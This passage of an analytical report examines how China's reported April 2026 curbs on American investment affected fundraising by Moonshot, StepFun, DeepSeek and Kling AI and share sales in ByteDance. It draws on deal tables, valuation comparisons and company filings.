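Onshoring also makes a sale like Manus's harder, because the buyer of a mainland company would have to register the change of ownership on the mainland. A lawyer told ION Analytics that foreign shareholders who sell may come under China's foreign exchange rules, which would let the authorities see more of their exits.

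Some AI companies could face ownership caps too. A mainland company in an industry closed to foreigners under the negative list, such as online publishing, needs official consent to list abroad. Its foreign shareholders may not take part in management, and they may hold no more than 10% each and 30% together. The fund with 5% would fit under these caps, but it would have to give up a board seat.

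### The case that foreigners keep their access

Mainland companies can have foreign shareholders, and H shares were already the usual route to a Hong Kong listing before the new limit was widely known. Of the 186 companies that applied to list in Hong Kong between January and 18 March 2026, about 154 planned to issue H shares and 27 were red chips, according to the market report *In 2026, there were 186 companies listed* (2026).

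Americans can also buy H shares, because the US outbound rule exempts ordinary purchases of listed stock. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Western banks were helping with Moonshot's planned listing and that American export controls had restricted chips but not capital. Once Moonshot lists, small American investors could own part of it more easily than they can today, when only large investors can join its funding rounds. Kenny Ng, a strategist at China Everbright Securities International, expected the limit to improve the quality of listed companies and protect investors in the long run.

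Foreign investors can still buy a company's H shares once it lists in Hong Kong, so China is not shutting out foreign capital altogether. That helps venture funds less, because they make their money by buying early. Moonshot was worth $2.5 billion in February 2024 and was seeking a valuation of about $50 billion before its listing, so an investor who waits for the H shares may pay 20 times as much for the same stake. Buyers on the exchange also get no board seat and little say in whether the company is ever sold, which may suit Beijing.

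Their access also depends on companies listing in Hong Kong. The CSRC has slowed approvals for these listings since September, especially for AI, chip and robot companies, according to AsiaOne. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) explains that DeepSeek plans to list in Shanghai, where international investors have less access.

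## How Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek raised money after April 2026

Moonshot and StepFun, which had both reportedly received the April instructions, raised about $8 billion between Bloomberg's report and the end of July. From January until the report, they had raised between $1.4 billion and $2.6 billion, depending on the source. DeepSeek, which had refused outside money for years, raised about $23 billion in two rounds. The restriction did not stop leading Chinese AI companies from raising money, but it is harder to tell whether they raised less than they otherwise would have or accepted worse terms.

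| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Main named investors | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | StepFun | Several hundred million dollars | Not given | Tencent, Qiming, 5Y Capital, a Shanghai state investment company | Chinese |
| November 2025 | Moonshot | Not given | $4.3bn | Not given | Not given |
| January 2026 | Moonshot | $700m | $10bn | State-linked investors, by one account | Chinese |
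| January 2026 | StepFun | $717m | Not given | Shanghai state funds, China Life's private equity arm, Tencent | Chinese |
| *24 April 2026* | *Bloomberg reports the instructions* | | | | |
| May 2026 | Moonshot | $2bn | $20bn | Meituan (lead), China Mobile, CPE | Chinese |
| May 2026 | StepFun | Almost $2.5bn | Not given | Huaqin, Longcheer, OmniVision, ZTE, Hong Kong's government investment company | Chinese |
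| June 2026 | DeepSeek | $7.4bn | Over $50bn | Its founder (largest), Tencent, CATL, a state AI fund | Chinese |
| July 2026 | Moonshot | $3.5bn | $35bn | None named | Unknown |
| By October 2026 | Moonshot | Undisclosed | About $50bn | None named | Unknown |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek | About $15.7bn | $91.7bn | Tencent, CATL, China Mobile, Citic Securities | Chinese |

Chinese investors can still bring in foreign money. Tencent and Meituan are listed companies with shareholders abroad, and Qiming and 5Y Capital manage dollar funds.

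### Moonshot

The Standard (2026) puts Moonshot's valuation at $4.3 billion in November 2025. It reached $10 billion by January and passed $20 billion on 7 May, when Yicai Global (2026) reported a round of about $2 billion led by the venture arm of the food delivery company Meituan. The news came from Huafeng Capital, and SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026) traces it to a social media post by an advisory firm that had worked on the deal. Such a firm knows the facts but also has an interest in announcing a success early.

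The announcement may have been premature. A month later, on 8 June, Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) still described the Meituan round as about to close. Perhaps the investors had agreed terms in May but not yet signed or paid. If so, Moonshot still had time after the April instructions to drop an American investor from the round.

Meituan's arm supplied only $200 million, a tenth of the total. The state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile invested through an affiliate, and so did CPE, formerly CITIC Private Equity. Nobody has published how much either invested, or a complete list of the investors who supplied the remaining $1.8 billion.

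The Standard counts three Moonshot rounds in 2026 through the Meituan round, totaling more than $3.9 billion. The January and Meituan rounds come to $2.7 billion, which leaves $1.2 billion unexplained. In March Moonshot was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion, so it may have raised some money at around that valuation before the Meituan round. Bloomberg Law does not seem to count that money as a separate round, because it called the round Moonshot began discussing in June the company's third in six months.

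In those June talks, Moonshot sought up to $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation, seven times the November figure (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*). It closed the round in late July with $3.5 billion. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), a Bloomberg story whose headline is in Singapore dollars, reports that the company had initially wanted $1 billion to $2 billion.

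Press reports give three different valuations for this Moonshot round. *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who put it at $30 billion. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) gives $31.5 billion, and Bloomberg reports $35 billion. The last two figures probably reflect the same price, since a company worth $31.5 billion before a round (its pre-money valuation) is worth $35 billion after raising $3.5 billion (its post-money valuation).

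Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in mid-July, while the round was still open. The valuation hardly changed from the $30 billion under discussion in June, presumably because the company and its investors had mostly agreed on it by then. The extra demand seems to have increased the amount raised and the valuation in the next round.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) reported on 5 August that this round had opened at that valuation. The best evidence that it closed is a Bloomberg story from early October, which Al Bayan's *50 مليار دولار تقييم «Moonshot AI» الصينية* (2026) carried in Arabic. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that a private round had closed and raised Moonshot's valuation to about $50 billion. The story doesn't include the amount raised or the investors' names, so it doesn't show whether any American took part.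 American participation seems unlikely, because the Financial Times had reported in August that Moonshot was bringing in state-backed investors to win regulators' approval for its listing.

The total Moonshot has raised is uncertain. In September, China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) put it at over $5.5 billion. Adding the July round to The Standard's figure for earlier in 2026 gives $7.4 billion, excluding any money raised in previous years.

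### StepFun

StepFun announced in January that it had raised more than 5 billion yuan ($717 million), according to Liu's *StepFun Raises $717 Million, Outpacing Newly Listed AI Rivals*. That was more than either Zhipu or MiniMax had raised by listing in Hong Kong the same month. Two figures have circulated for StepFun's round, and the announcement supports the higher one.

StepFun's named investors were Chinese, and some were state-owned, well before anyone reportedly told it to refuse American money. Lin, in *China’s investors double down on AI frontrunners*, lists a fund of Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, the private equity arm of the insurer China Life, and a fund from the city of Wuxi, alongside older backers such as Tencent and Qiming. 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026) records that the Shanghai state company had also invested in December 2024.

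Two weeks after Bloomberg's report, *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion* (Lv, 2026) reported that StepFun was about to complete a round more than three times as large. The new investors were mostly manufacturers. Huaqin and Longcheer make phones and other devices for other brands, OmniVision makes image sensors, and ZTE makes telecoms equipment. Hong Kong's government investment company also joined. StepFun could hardly have raised that much in two weeks, so it must have begun negotiating before 24 April, though perhaps after regulators first spoke to it.

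Qiming and 5Y Capital invested in January. Neither is among the investors the press named in May, though those lists were incomplete. Their absence would fit a company becoming wary of fund managers with foreign limited partners, but earlier investors also often skip later rounds.

StepFun's valuation in the May round is also unclear. In June, key investors were proposing a valuation of up to $12 billion for its stock market listing, according to 凤凰网科技. If the May round valued StepFun at that much or less, the company sold at least a fifth of itself. Moonshot sold a tenth of itself in July and raised $1 billion more than StepFun had in May.

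### DeepSeek

No report names DeepSeek among the companies that received the April instructions, and it had no outside investors to lose. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had paid for its research out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek started looking for money in April. Its reported valuation rose from $10 billion in the middle of that month to $20 billion within three weeks, and to between $45 billion and $50 billion by 6 May, according to Lazarus.

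DeepSeek's round closed in June, raising $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Gordon reports that Liang invested the most, 20 billion yuan (almost $3 billion), so outsiders supplied only about $4.4 billion. Gordon doubts that DeepSeek needed the cash. Competitors had been luring its researchers away with stock options, and an outside valuation let DeepSeek show its staff what their shares were worth.

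Lazarus had expected China's main chip investment fund to lead the round and described DeepSeek's first outside investment as coming from the government. When the round closed, the state investor was instead the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, and Liang had invested more than the fund. Private companies such as Tencent, the online retailer JD.com and the battery maker CATL also invested.

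Within weeks DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan more, but it then paused the fundraising. In late July it told some investors that they would not be signing agreements in the coming days as planned, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. Their sources blamed the pause partly on Liang's annoyance at online posts about remarks he had made to investors. Chinese media reported that he had talked about the industry's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States, but Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. The article does not connect the pause with foreign capital.

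When the talks resumed, DeepSeek's target grew to 50 billion yuan and then to 100 billion. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reported that the money was mainly for computing power. DeepSeek was building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia at the time. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites earlier press reports that the final figure was about 105.5 billion yuan, or $15.7 billion.

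DeepSeek has not announced the amount it raised, but company registration records seen by Yicai Global in November show that a partnership of the new investors owns 17.3% of the company. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that stake is worth about 106 billion yuan, very close to the reported sum. The match is weak evidence if the valuation was calculated from that sum. This is the year's best-documented round because the stake and the investors' names come from official records.

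### National totals

Estimates of total investment in Chinese AI differ widely. According to Lazarus, PitchBook has counted $10 billion to $11 billion of venture deals a year since 2024. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that Beijing's AI sector alone raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, over 30% of China's total. That implies a national total of roughly 300 billion yuan, or $45 billion, in six months.

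Part of the difference is real growth. PitchBook's annual figure covers 2024 and 2025. Tng's figures for the foreign share of investment imply that Chinese AI companies raised about $9 billion between January and 12 April 2026, nearly as much as in a normal full year. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun raised about $14.5 billion in the first half of 2026, if the Meituan round counts.

Different definitions probably explain most of the remaining gap. PitchBook counts sales of shares in private companies to investors. Beijing's "financing volume" has no published definition, so the two figures can't be compared. It could include stock market listings, bonds and bank loans, and "AI industry" could cover chip factories and data centres. Moonshot's $3.9 billion is about 26 billion yuan, over a quarter of Beijing's total, which suggests the official figure is not absurdly large.

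Neither total helps much in judging the restriction, because the official one doesn't separate foreign money from Chinese, and PitchBook's breakdown of foreign participation stops 12 days before Bloomberg's report. But both suggest that the boom was under way before regulators' reported instructions became public, so simply comparing fundraising before and after April would be misleading.

### Revenue, the market and the American rule

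Moonshot's valuation rose after April largely because its business grew. The usual measure of the size of such a business is annual recurring revenue, which is roughly the current month's revenue from subscriptions and regular customers multiplied by 12.

| 2026 | Valuation | Annual recurring revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (price sought) | $18bn | Just over $0.1bn | Under 180 |
| May | $20bn | $0.2bn | 100 |
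| July | $35bn | $0.3bn (June) | 117 |
| October | $50bn | $1bn | 50 |

Between May and October, Moonshot's valuation rose two and a half times while its revenue rose fivefold, so by October investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue. That doesn't necessarily mean the restriction hurt Moonshot, because the ratio usually falls as a company grows, and investors had been discussing the $50 billion price since July, when revenue was much smaller. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* also reports that Moonshot's revenue had led it to prepare for a listing before K3 came out.

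The whole market was rising too. Zhipu is a useful comparison because its shares were already trading in Hong Kong, and no report suggests that Americans needed approval to buy them. Its market value rose 48%, from HK$424.6 billion (about $54 billion) when The Standard reported on the Meituan round to $80 billion in Dina's account of 8 June. Over about the same period, Moonshot went from a valuation of $20 billion to seeking one 50% higher, at $30 billion. An asking price and a share price are not strictly comparable, and a few weeks is a short time. But if losing American bidders had badly damaged Moonshot, it probably would not have kept pace with Zhipu, which had not lost them.

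The restriction could have kept out roughly $0.6 billion to $1.7 billion of the $8 billion that Moonshot and StepFun raised between late April and July. This range applies Tng's foreign shares of AI investment, 7.1% for 2025 and 21.6% for early 2026, to that total. Both ends are probably too high, because Tng's shares count the whole value of each deal and include foreign investors who aren't American. Moonshot's July round alone exceeded the top of its target by $1.5 billion, which could have replaced most or all of the missing American money.

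The US outbound rule may have kept some Americans away regardless of what Beijing wanted. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. If K3 uses the same proportion of its parameters for each token as K2 does, it uses about 90 billion, and training it on 18.6 trillion tokens would have crossed the threshold above which the rule bars Americans from investing. That is only a fifth more tokens than Moonshot used for K2. By the summer, the rule may therefore have barred American funds from investing in Moonshot. They also had reason to be cautious because a White House official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips.

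The Chinese restriction could therefore have been the main obstacle only for a short period, from the spring until K3's training passed the threshold, if it did. The two May rounds fall within that period, but both companies had probably found many of their investors before 24 April. Regulators had also been talking to companies for some weeks by then, and nobody has published the dates of those talks.

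A convincing test of the restriction's effect would need two groups of similar private start-ups, all small enough for Americans to invest in under US law. Regulators would have spoken to only the first group. A researcher would then compare how share prices, the size of the stakes sold and the time each round took changed in the two groups after those conversations. If prices rose by 60% in the first group and 80% in the second, the restriction would appear to have left the first group's prices about 11% lower than they would have been.

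The comparison would still be unreliable because regulators seem to have started with the strongest companies, whose prices might have risen faster anyway. Companies in the second group may also have read Bloomberg's report and turned Americans away as a precaution. If so, the restriction affected both groups, and comparing them would make it look harmless. The bids a company refused would be better evidence than the rounds it completed, but only the company and the bidders know about those bids.

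### The cost of losing American investors

China could lose by this policy even if its AI companies raise as much money as before. A popular company can replace an American investor but still get a slightly lower price for its shares, because fewer investors are bidding. In July Moonshot sold 10% of itself for $3.5 billion. If American bidders had pushed the price up by a tenth, Moonshot could have raised the same money by selling about 9.2%. Its existing owners would have kept another 0.8%, worth nearly $300 million, but a loss of that size wouldn't show up in the fundraising figures.

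Dollars held outside China are also easier to spend abroad than yuan, because China controls how much money companies may take out of the country. A start-up that wants to rent computing power abroad or hire in California would therefore rather have dollars. Besides American investors, Gulf and Southeast Asian funds have dollars, and Moonshot earns some from foreign customers.

American investors provide help as well as money, and the US outbound rule was meant to deny that help to some Chinese start-ups. If that help is as valuable as the Treasury believes, Beijing is now also keeping it from them. Lazarus described the two policies as doors closing at the same time. China also gives up less by restricting American investment when the US already restricts it.

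Moonshot, at least, seems to have kept its foreign connections. After K3 came out, it was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting the model in return for a share of the revenue, according to China Money Network. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank were working on its listing. Moonshot didn't need an American shareholder to get the hosting talks, because American companies wanted to offer its model to their customers.

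A start-up with ten employees and no product has nothing comparable to offer. A well-known investor's introduction may be worth more to it than the money, and if the restriction does serious harm, it is probably to companies like this. There are no reports of regulators speaking to companies this small. But founders who hope to become the next Moonshot may avoid American money from the start, and American funds may not invest in a company that would have to turn them away as soon as it succeeded.

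The Chinese money now pouring into the market may not reach these companies. Lin saw the January StepFun round as a sign of consolidation, with investors concentrating on a few leaders. PitchBook put the median Chinese AI deal in 2026 at $7.4 million, up from $4 million in 2020, so ordinary start-ups can evidently still raise money, but the median does not show whether fewer of them are doing so.

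Companies can also do without foreign investors most easily during a boom. If Chinese investors lose interest in AI, companies that have shut out Americans will have fewer other sources of money. But American money offered little protection in the last downturn. After 2021, dollar funds shrank along with yuan funds, while the state kept investing.

Domestic investors seem to have supplied enough money to fill the gap for Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek, but it is a little misleading to call this a response to the April instructions. Government-linked investors had been expanding in AI since 2018, and private companies put up much of the new money. Tencent and funds backed by CATL each supplied about 9.6% of DeepSeek's November round, or about $1.5 billion each. China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, both state-controlled, supplied about $1.2 billion each.

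### What state money changes

DeepSeek's June round is the clearest example of the terms a state investor can get. According to The Information, as Gordon recounts, commercial investors including Tencent, JD.com and CATL agreed not to sell their shares for five years and got no voting rights. The state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested directly, with voting rights and no restriction on selling.

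DeepSeek hopes to list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027. If it does, Tencent would have to hold its shares until about June 2031, four years after they started trading. The state fund could sell much sooner, subject to the stock exchange's waiting period. Investors normally expect a discount for giving up their votes and their right to sell, but many wanted to own part of DeepSeek so badly that they accepted these terms at a valuation of more than $50 billion.

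An American venture fund would have found the terms hard to accept, even if both governments had allowed it to invest, because it has to return cash to its limited partners on a schedule. Tencent and CATL have no such deadline, and they may value a close relationship with DeepSeek to help their own businesses.

The state fund's votes do not give it control. All the outside investors in June together bought less than a tenth of the company, and Liang had owned nearly all of it before then. But the votes give the fund a formal say, and a state-owned shareholder can be hard to ignore even if its stake is small. As an owner, the fund could object to a foreign investor or a sale abroad without a regulator having to step in.

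The November investors hold their shares through the partnership. A partnership's manager normally casts its votes, so these investors may have little direct influence either. Neither DeepSeek nor the investors have published the terms. The state AI fund is not among the investors Yicai Global names, and the partnership's 17.3% accounts for essentially all the new shares, so the fund probably did not make another direct investment.

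State investors may also want different things from a company than private investors do. Kaidi Gao, an analyst at PitchBook, told Lazarus that the Chinese state knows it can't match Nvidia, so it puts money where it can get results quickly, such as semiconductors, computing infrastructure and hardware. The median Chinese semiconductor round reached $30.5 million in 2026, four times the median for AI. A language model developer that takes state money might come under pressure to use Chinese chips even if foreign ones would suit it better, though this is speculation in DeepSeek's case. DeepSeek's managers have told investors that research will come before short-term profit, and a state fund may well tolerate that for longer than a venture fund would.

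StepFun wants to put its models into phones, cars and other devices. Its shareholders Huaqin, Longcheer and ZTE make some of these devices, so they can also be customers, which a Californian fund could not easily be. Their help is worth most in China, however, and an investor that is also a customer may not want StepFun to sell the same technology to a competitor.

Some of the same investors also appear in several deals. Tencent owns shares in Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek, and develops its own language models. China Mobile invested in Moonshot in May and DeepSeek in November. *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong* (Jiang, 2026) reported that state investment vehicles also joined the $3 billion round of Kling AI, a video generator. A venture fund usually avoids backing direct competitors, because each will worry about what the fund tells the other. With American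 investors gone, start-ups have fewer alternatives to shareholders who also own part of their rivals.

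## American investors in Kling AI and ByteDance after April 2026

In June 2026, General Atlantic, a New York investment firm, was in talks to buy into Kling AI, the video-generation business of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. Earlier in the year it had been trying to sell some of its ByteDance shares. Because Kuaishou is listed in Hong Kong, it had to publish far more about the investors in the Kling round than Moonshot or StepFun did about theirs.

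### The talks over Kling

Kuaishou announced in May that it would reorganise Kling and bring in outside investors. In June, Bloomberg reported that General Atlantic was in early talks to lead the funding round, according to The Next Web's *General Atlantic wants to back China’s Kling AI at $18bn* (2026). Kling wanted to raise more than $2 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, down from the $20 billion it had first hoped for. Kuaishou's shares rose by as much as 8.9% on the news. Both firms declined to comment.

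The talks are evidence about the April instructions even if nothing came of them. *美媒：快手可灵拟引入泛大西洋投资，投后估值1300亿* (胡, 2026), a Chinese article that also relied on Bloomberg, reports that Kuaishou wanted a prominent American firm as an important shareholder before Kling's stock market listing. That would be a strange goal if regulators had told Kuaishou to refuse American money two months earlier. Perhaps regulators had not spoken to Kuaishou, which Bloomberg did not name in April, or perhaps Kuaishou expected them to approve this investor.

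### Who invested

Kuaishou signed the investment agreement on 2 July. Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026) lists 38 investors, counting two Tencent companies as one, who promised a total of about $2.8 billion. Two more investors joined on 31 August and brought the round to its $3 billion limit, according to Kuaishou's *Updates to the Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions* (2026). General Atlantic is not among the investors in either filing, and neither filing identifies any investor as American.

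Most of the money came from Chinese investors. A partnership linked to the Shanghai government invested the most, about $248 million. The national AI fund that had invested in DeepSeek supplied $205 million, and Tencent and Alibaba supplied $200 million each. A partnership owned mainly by Huace, a producer of television dramas, invested $70 million, and Baidu invested $50 million. No investor supplied more than 9% of the total, so none seems to have taken the leading role that General Atlantic had been discussing.

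Eleven of the investing companies and funds are registered outside mainland China. Together they supplied $493 million, or 16% of the round:

| Investor | Registered in | Final amount | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPE Spruce | British Virgin Islands | $125m | A Cayman fund run by CPE, which also invested in Moonshot |
| Parallel Mars | Cayman Islands | $100m | Tencent |
| BlueFive | Abu Dhabi | $80m | Hazem Ben-Gacem, its controlling owner |
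| PMF Select Polaris | British Virgin Islands | $39m | A fund whose manager belongs to Zhou Taolue |
| QM323 | Hong Kong | $30m | A Cayman fund run by Qiming |
| Wealth Investment V | Hong Kong | $30m | A Cayman fund run by a Citic Securities company |
| Hundreds Plus | Cayman Islands | $30m | A fund whose manager belongs to a trust with a Singaporean trustee |
| Charoen Pokphand Robot | Hong Kong | $19m | Two individuals, with equal shares |
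| Atypical Holdings | Hong Kong | $15m | A Cayman fund run by a Kuaishou director |
| Neumann Intelligence I | British Virgin Islands | $15m | Another Kuaishou director |
| Monolith Kling Fund | Cayman Islands | $10m | A fund run by Cao Xi, with a Hong Kong company's subsidiary as a large limited partner |

Offshore registration alone doesn't make an investor foreign in any important sense. Tencent's company, for example, is registered offshore but belongs to a Chinese group. BlueFive is the most clearly foreign investor. Kuaishou traces the Charoen Pokphand company, which shares its name with a Thai conglomerate, to two individuals but does not give their nationalities.

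American money may still have entered the round through limited partners. Kuaishou generally names a fund's backers only if they own at least 30%, or in a few cases a third, so it could leave out ten American endowments that each supplied a tenth of a fund. Seven of the eleven offshore investors are funds or belong to funds. They invested $279 million, so American limited partners could have supplied at most 9% of the round through them, and probably supplied much less. A mainland fund could also have some American money.

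The August changes slightly favoured mainland money. Three offshore funds, PMF Select Polaris, Hundreds Plus and Monolith Kling, cut their combined investment from $134 million to $79 million. Cao Xi, who runs the Monolith fund, also controls the manager of a mainland fund that raised its investment from 700 million yuan to 937 million. This resembles the switch from dollar to renminbi funds that Moonshot's investors could make when the company moves onshore. But the changes don't show a general move against offshore money. Kuaishou gives no reason for them, a mainland fund also cut its investment, and the Kuaishou director behind Neumann added $5 million.

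### Foreign ownership of Kling

Kuaishou states that the company receiving the investment, Beijing Kling, will become a "foreign-invested enterprise", the legal term for a mainland company with a foreign shareholder. Until the reorganisation, Beijing Kling belonged to a mainland company that Kuaishou controlled by contract, the VIE arrangement common among internet companies. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Kuaishou will buy Beijing Kling outright and own about 66% of it after the round and the planned share awards to staff. (Kuaishou will own another 2% through a mainland subsidiary.)

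China therefore doesn't seem to have banned foreign ownership of leading AI companies outright, but this evidence is weak because the "foreign" majority owner is a Hong Kong company that belongs to a Chinese business. Better evidence is that BlueFive, an Abu Dhabi investor, bought $80 million of new shares in a Chinese AI developer more than two months after Bloomberg reported the April instructions. That purchase fits a restriction aimed at Americans in particular.

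Kling could still have difficulty getting the value-added telecommunications licence it needs. The negative list caps foreign ownership in that category at 50%, with exceptions, and Kuaishou does not explain how a company with a 66% Hong Kong shareholder will qualify. If Kling fails to get a licence it needs within nine months of the payment deadline, the investors can demand their money back.

The published conditions for completing the investment do not include NDRC approval of any shareholder. This would be expected if the April instructions did not apply to Kling, or if they did apply but the round had no direct American investors.

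Americans can still invest in Kling indirectly by buying Kuaishou's shares in Hong Kong. Kuaishou will keep 68% of Kling, though its shareholders are also investing in the rest of its business.

### Possible reasons for General Atlantic's absence

Neither firm seems to have explained publicly why General Atlantic did not invest. There are several possibilities:

- **Chinese officials.** Regulators may have objected, or Kuaishou may have dropped the talks because it expected them to.
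- **American law.** The US outbound rule may have required General Atlantic to notify the Treasury or barred the investment, depending on how much computation Kuaishou used to train Kling. The filings do not give a figure.
- **Price.** General Atlantic may have thought $18 billion too much for a business that lost 1.9 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 1.1 billion.
- **Structure.** Investors had to buy into a mainland company, while dollar funds usually prefer an offshore one.
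- **Time and room.** The talks were at an early stage in mid-June, and Kuaishou signed with other investors about two weeks later.
- **The report.** Bloomberg's sources may have exaggerated how serious the talks were.

The structure is a weak explanation, since Qiming, CPE and BlueFive all invested from offshore. The price may have mattered more, although Kling's revenue was growing quickly. By March, revenue was running at about $500 million a year, and the valuation was 36 times that. Investors also have some protection, because they can generally ask Kling to buy back their shares at the original price plus 8% simple interest a year if it does not list by 30 October 2031. An investor who put in $100 million would receive about $140 million after five years, if Kling could pay.

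New investors could join for 60 days after the signing, so lack of time is a weaker explanation for General Atlantic's absence than it seems. But there may have been no room for it by then. In July Kuaishou had left room for exactly 1.4 billion yuan from later investors, and the national AI fund invested that amount on the last day. Kuaishou had probably reserved that room for the fund.

A Chinese objection is plausible because the April instructions reportedly targeted this kind of investment. The objection might also not have become public. A $1 billion investment would have bought General Atlantic only 5.6% of Kling, probably too little to trigger the formal security review, so officials would more likely have given informal guidance. But the absence of one investor is weak evidence of an objection, and American law could also explain it.

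Losing a bidder did not obviously hurt Kling's fundraising. Kling raised about $3 billion, $1 billion more than the minimum reported in June, at the same $18 billion valuation. That valuation includes the new money, so investors valued the existing business at $15 billion, compared with up to $16 billion if Kling had raised only the minimum. Kling may have accepted a slightly lower price after losing the bidder, but the difference could also come from rounding in the June reports or from Kuaishou's decision to take more money.

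### How investors trade ByteDance shares

General Atlantic had the opposite problem with ByteDance, where it was trying to get money out. ByteDance has never listed on a stock exchange, so its shareholders can sell privately to another investor or wait for the company to offer to buy back shares. In 2025, ByteDance bought shares from its American staff at a valuation of $312 billion, according to The Standard's *ByteDance to buy back US staff shares at US312b valuation*. The same article names the American asset managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price among ByteDance's major investors.

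Private companies commonly reserve the right to approve a sale of their shares or to buy the shares first. The reported restriction depends on ByteDance having some such power, but its terms don't seem to be public, so it is unclear who at the company gives consent and on what grounds it may refuse.

If Bloomberg's account is right, General Atlantic could sell its ByteDance stake to a Chinese or Gulf fund with whatever consent ByteDance normally requires, but a sale to another American firm would also need the Chinese government's consent. The restriction would not apply to a buyback, because ByteDance would be the buyer.

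Buybacks have been the most regular way for investors to sell their ByteDance shares. ByteDance first offered investors a buyback in 2022, agreeing to buy up to $3 billion of shares at $177 each. The South China Morning Post reported that some small shareholders opposed it because of the low valuation, but a shareholders' meeting approved it. The next year, ByteDance offered to buy up to $5 billion of shares at about $160 each, according to The Star's *TikTok owner ByteDance offers to buy back US$5 billion* (2023). By late 2024, the company's valuation had recovered to about $300 billion, according to Edwards's *TikTok parent ByteDance valued at about $300 billion, WSJ says* (2024).

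Outside buyers have sometimes paid much more. In November 2025 the investment arm of Bank of China auctioned a block of ByteDance shares priced at roughly $200 million, which valued the company at $360 billion. Cao and Fan report in *ByteDance's valuation soars to US$480b in share auction* that as many as seven bidders took part. Capital Today, a Chinese venture firm, won by paying about $300 million, at a valuation of $480 billion. (The figures are approximate, since a rise in valuation from $360 billion to $480 billion would raise the price of a $200 million block to only $267 million.) One of Cao and Fan's sources said the block drew bids because such large ones are rare.

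### General Atlantic's planned sale

In February 2026 General Atlantic was selling part of its stake in ByteDance at a price that valued the company at $550 billion, according to a Reuters story carried by Zawya. It had first invested in 2017, when ByteDance was worth about $20 billion. Some of the funds holding the shares were nearing the end of their terms and had to return cash to their limited partners. General Atlantic's chief executive, Bill Ford, sat on ByteDance's board.

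One of Reuters' sources said the firm hoped to complete the sale in March. No later report seems to confirm that it did, and the size of the stake and the buyer's name are also unknown. A sale completed in March would have come before Bloomberg's report, though perhaps not before regulators began speaking to companies. If the sale slipped into late April or beyond, whether it went ahead could have depended on the buyer's nationality.

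At about the same time, HongShan was raising a "continuation fund", a new fund that buys assets from a manager's older funds so that limited partners who want cash can leave and others can stay. The new fund was to buy ByteDance shares at a valuation of $350 billion to $370 billion. If American limited partners provided some of its money, the transfer might count as a sale to American investors. This is unclear from Bloomberg's account of the restriction, because HongShan would manage the shares both before and after the transfer.

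| Date | Seller | Buyer | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Investors | ByteDance | $300bn |
| December 2023 | Investors | ByteDance | $268bn |
| November 2024 | Shareholders in the annual buyback | ByteDance | About $300bn |
| August 2025 | Employees | ByteDance | Over $330bn |
| November 2025 | Bank of China's investment arm | Capital Today | $480bn |
| Early 2026 (planned) | Older HongShan funds | A new HongShan fund | $350bn to $370bn |
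| February 2026 (planned) | General Atlantic | Not named | $550bn |
| *24 April 2026* | *Bloomberg reports the instructions* | | |
| November 2026 (offer) | Investors | ByteDance | About $400bn |

ByteDance's August 2025 price was $200.41 a share, according to Arab News' *TikTok owner ByteDance sets valuation at over $330 billion as revenue grows* (2025).

In the table, $550 billion is the valuation at which General Atlantic was selling ByteDance shares, and $400 billion is the valuation at which the company offers to buy shares back. The difference is weak evidence that ByteDance lost more than a quarter of its value after April, because a similar gap existed before the restriction. In November 2025, Capital Today's price was about 45% above that of the employee buyback a few months earlier. Comparing only buybacks, ByteDance's valuation rose by about 20% in a year. A sale between outside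 investors since April would be a fairer test, but none seems to have become public.

### The November 2026 buyback

The Information, which saw a letter to shareholders, reported in *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* that ByteDance plans to buy back up to $6 billion of shares from existing investors. *Στα 400 δισ. δολάρια η αποτίμηση της ByteDance* (Ζαφειροπούλου, 2026) gives the price as $241.35 a share, based on Bloomberg's account of the letter.

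American shareholders can presumably take part in the buyback, but $6 billion is 1.5% of the company. A fund with a 2% stake, worth $8 billion, could not sell all of it to ByteDance even if no other shareholder wanted to sell. If ByteDance cancels the shares it buys, American shareholders who keep theirs will own a slightly larger percentage of the company without buying anything. A 2% stake, for example, would become about 2.03%.

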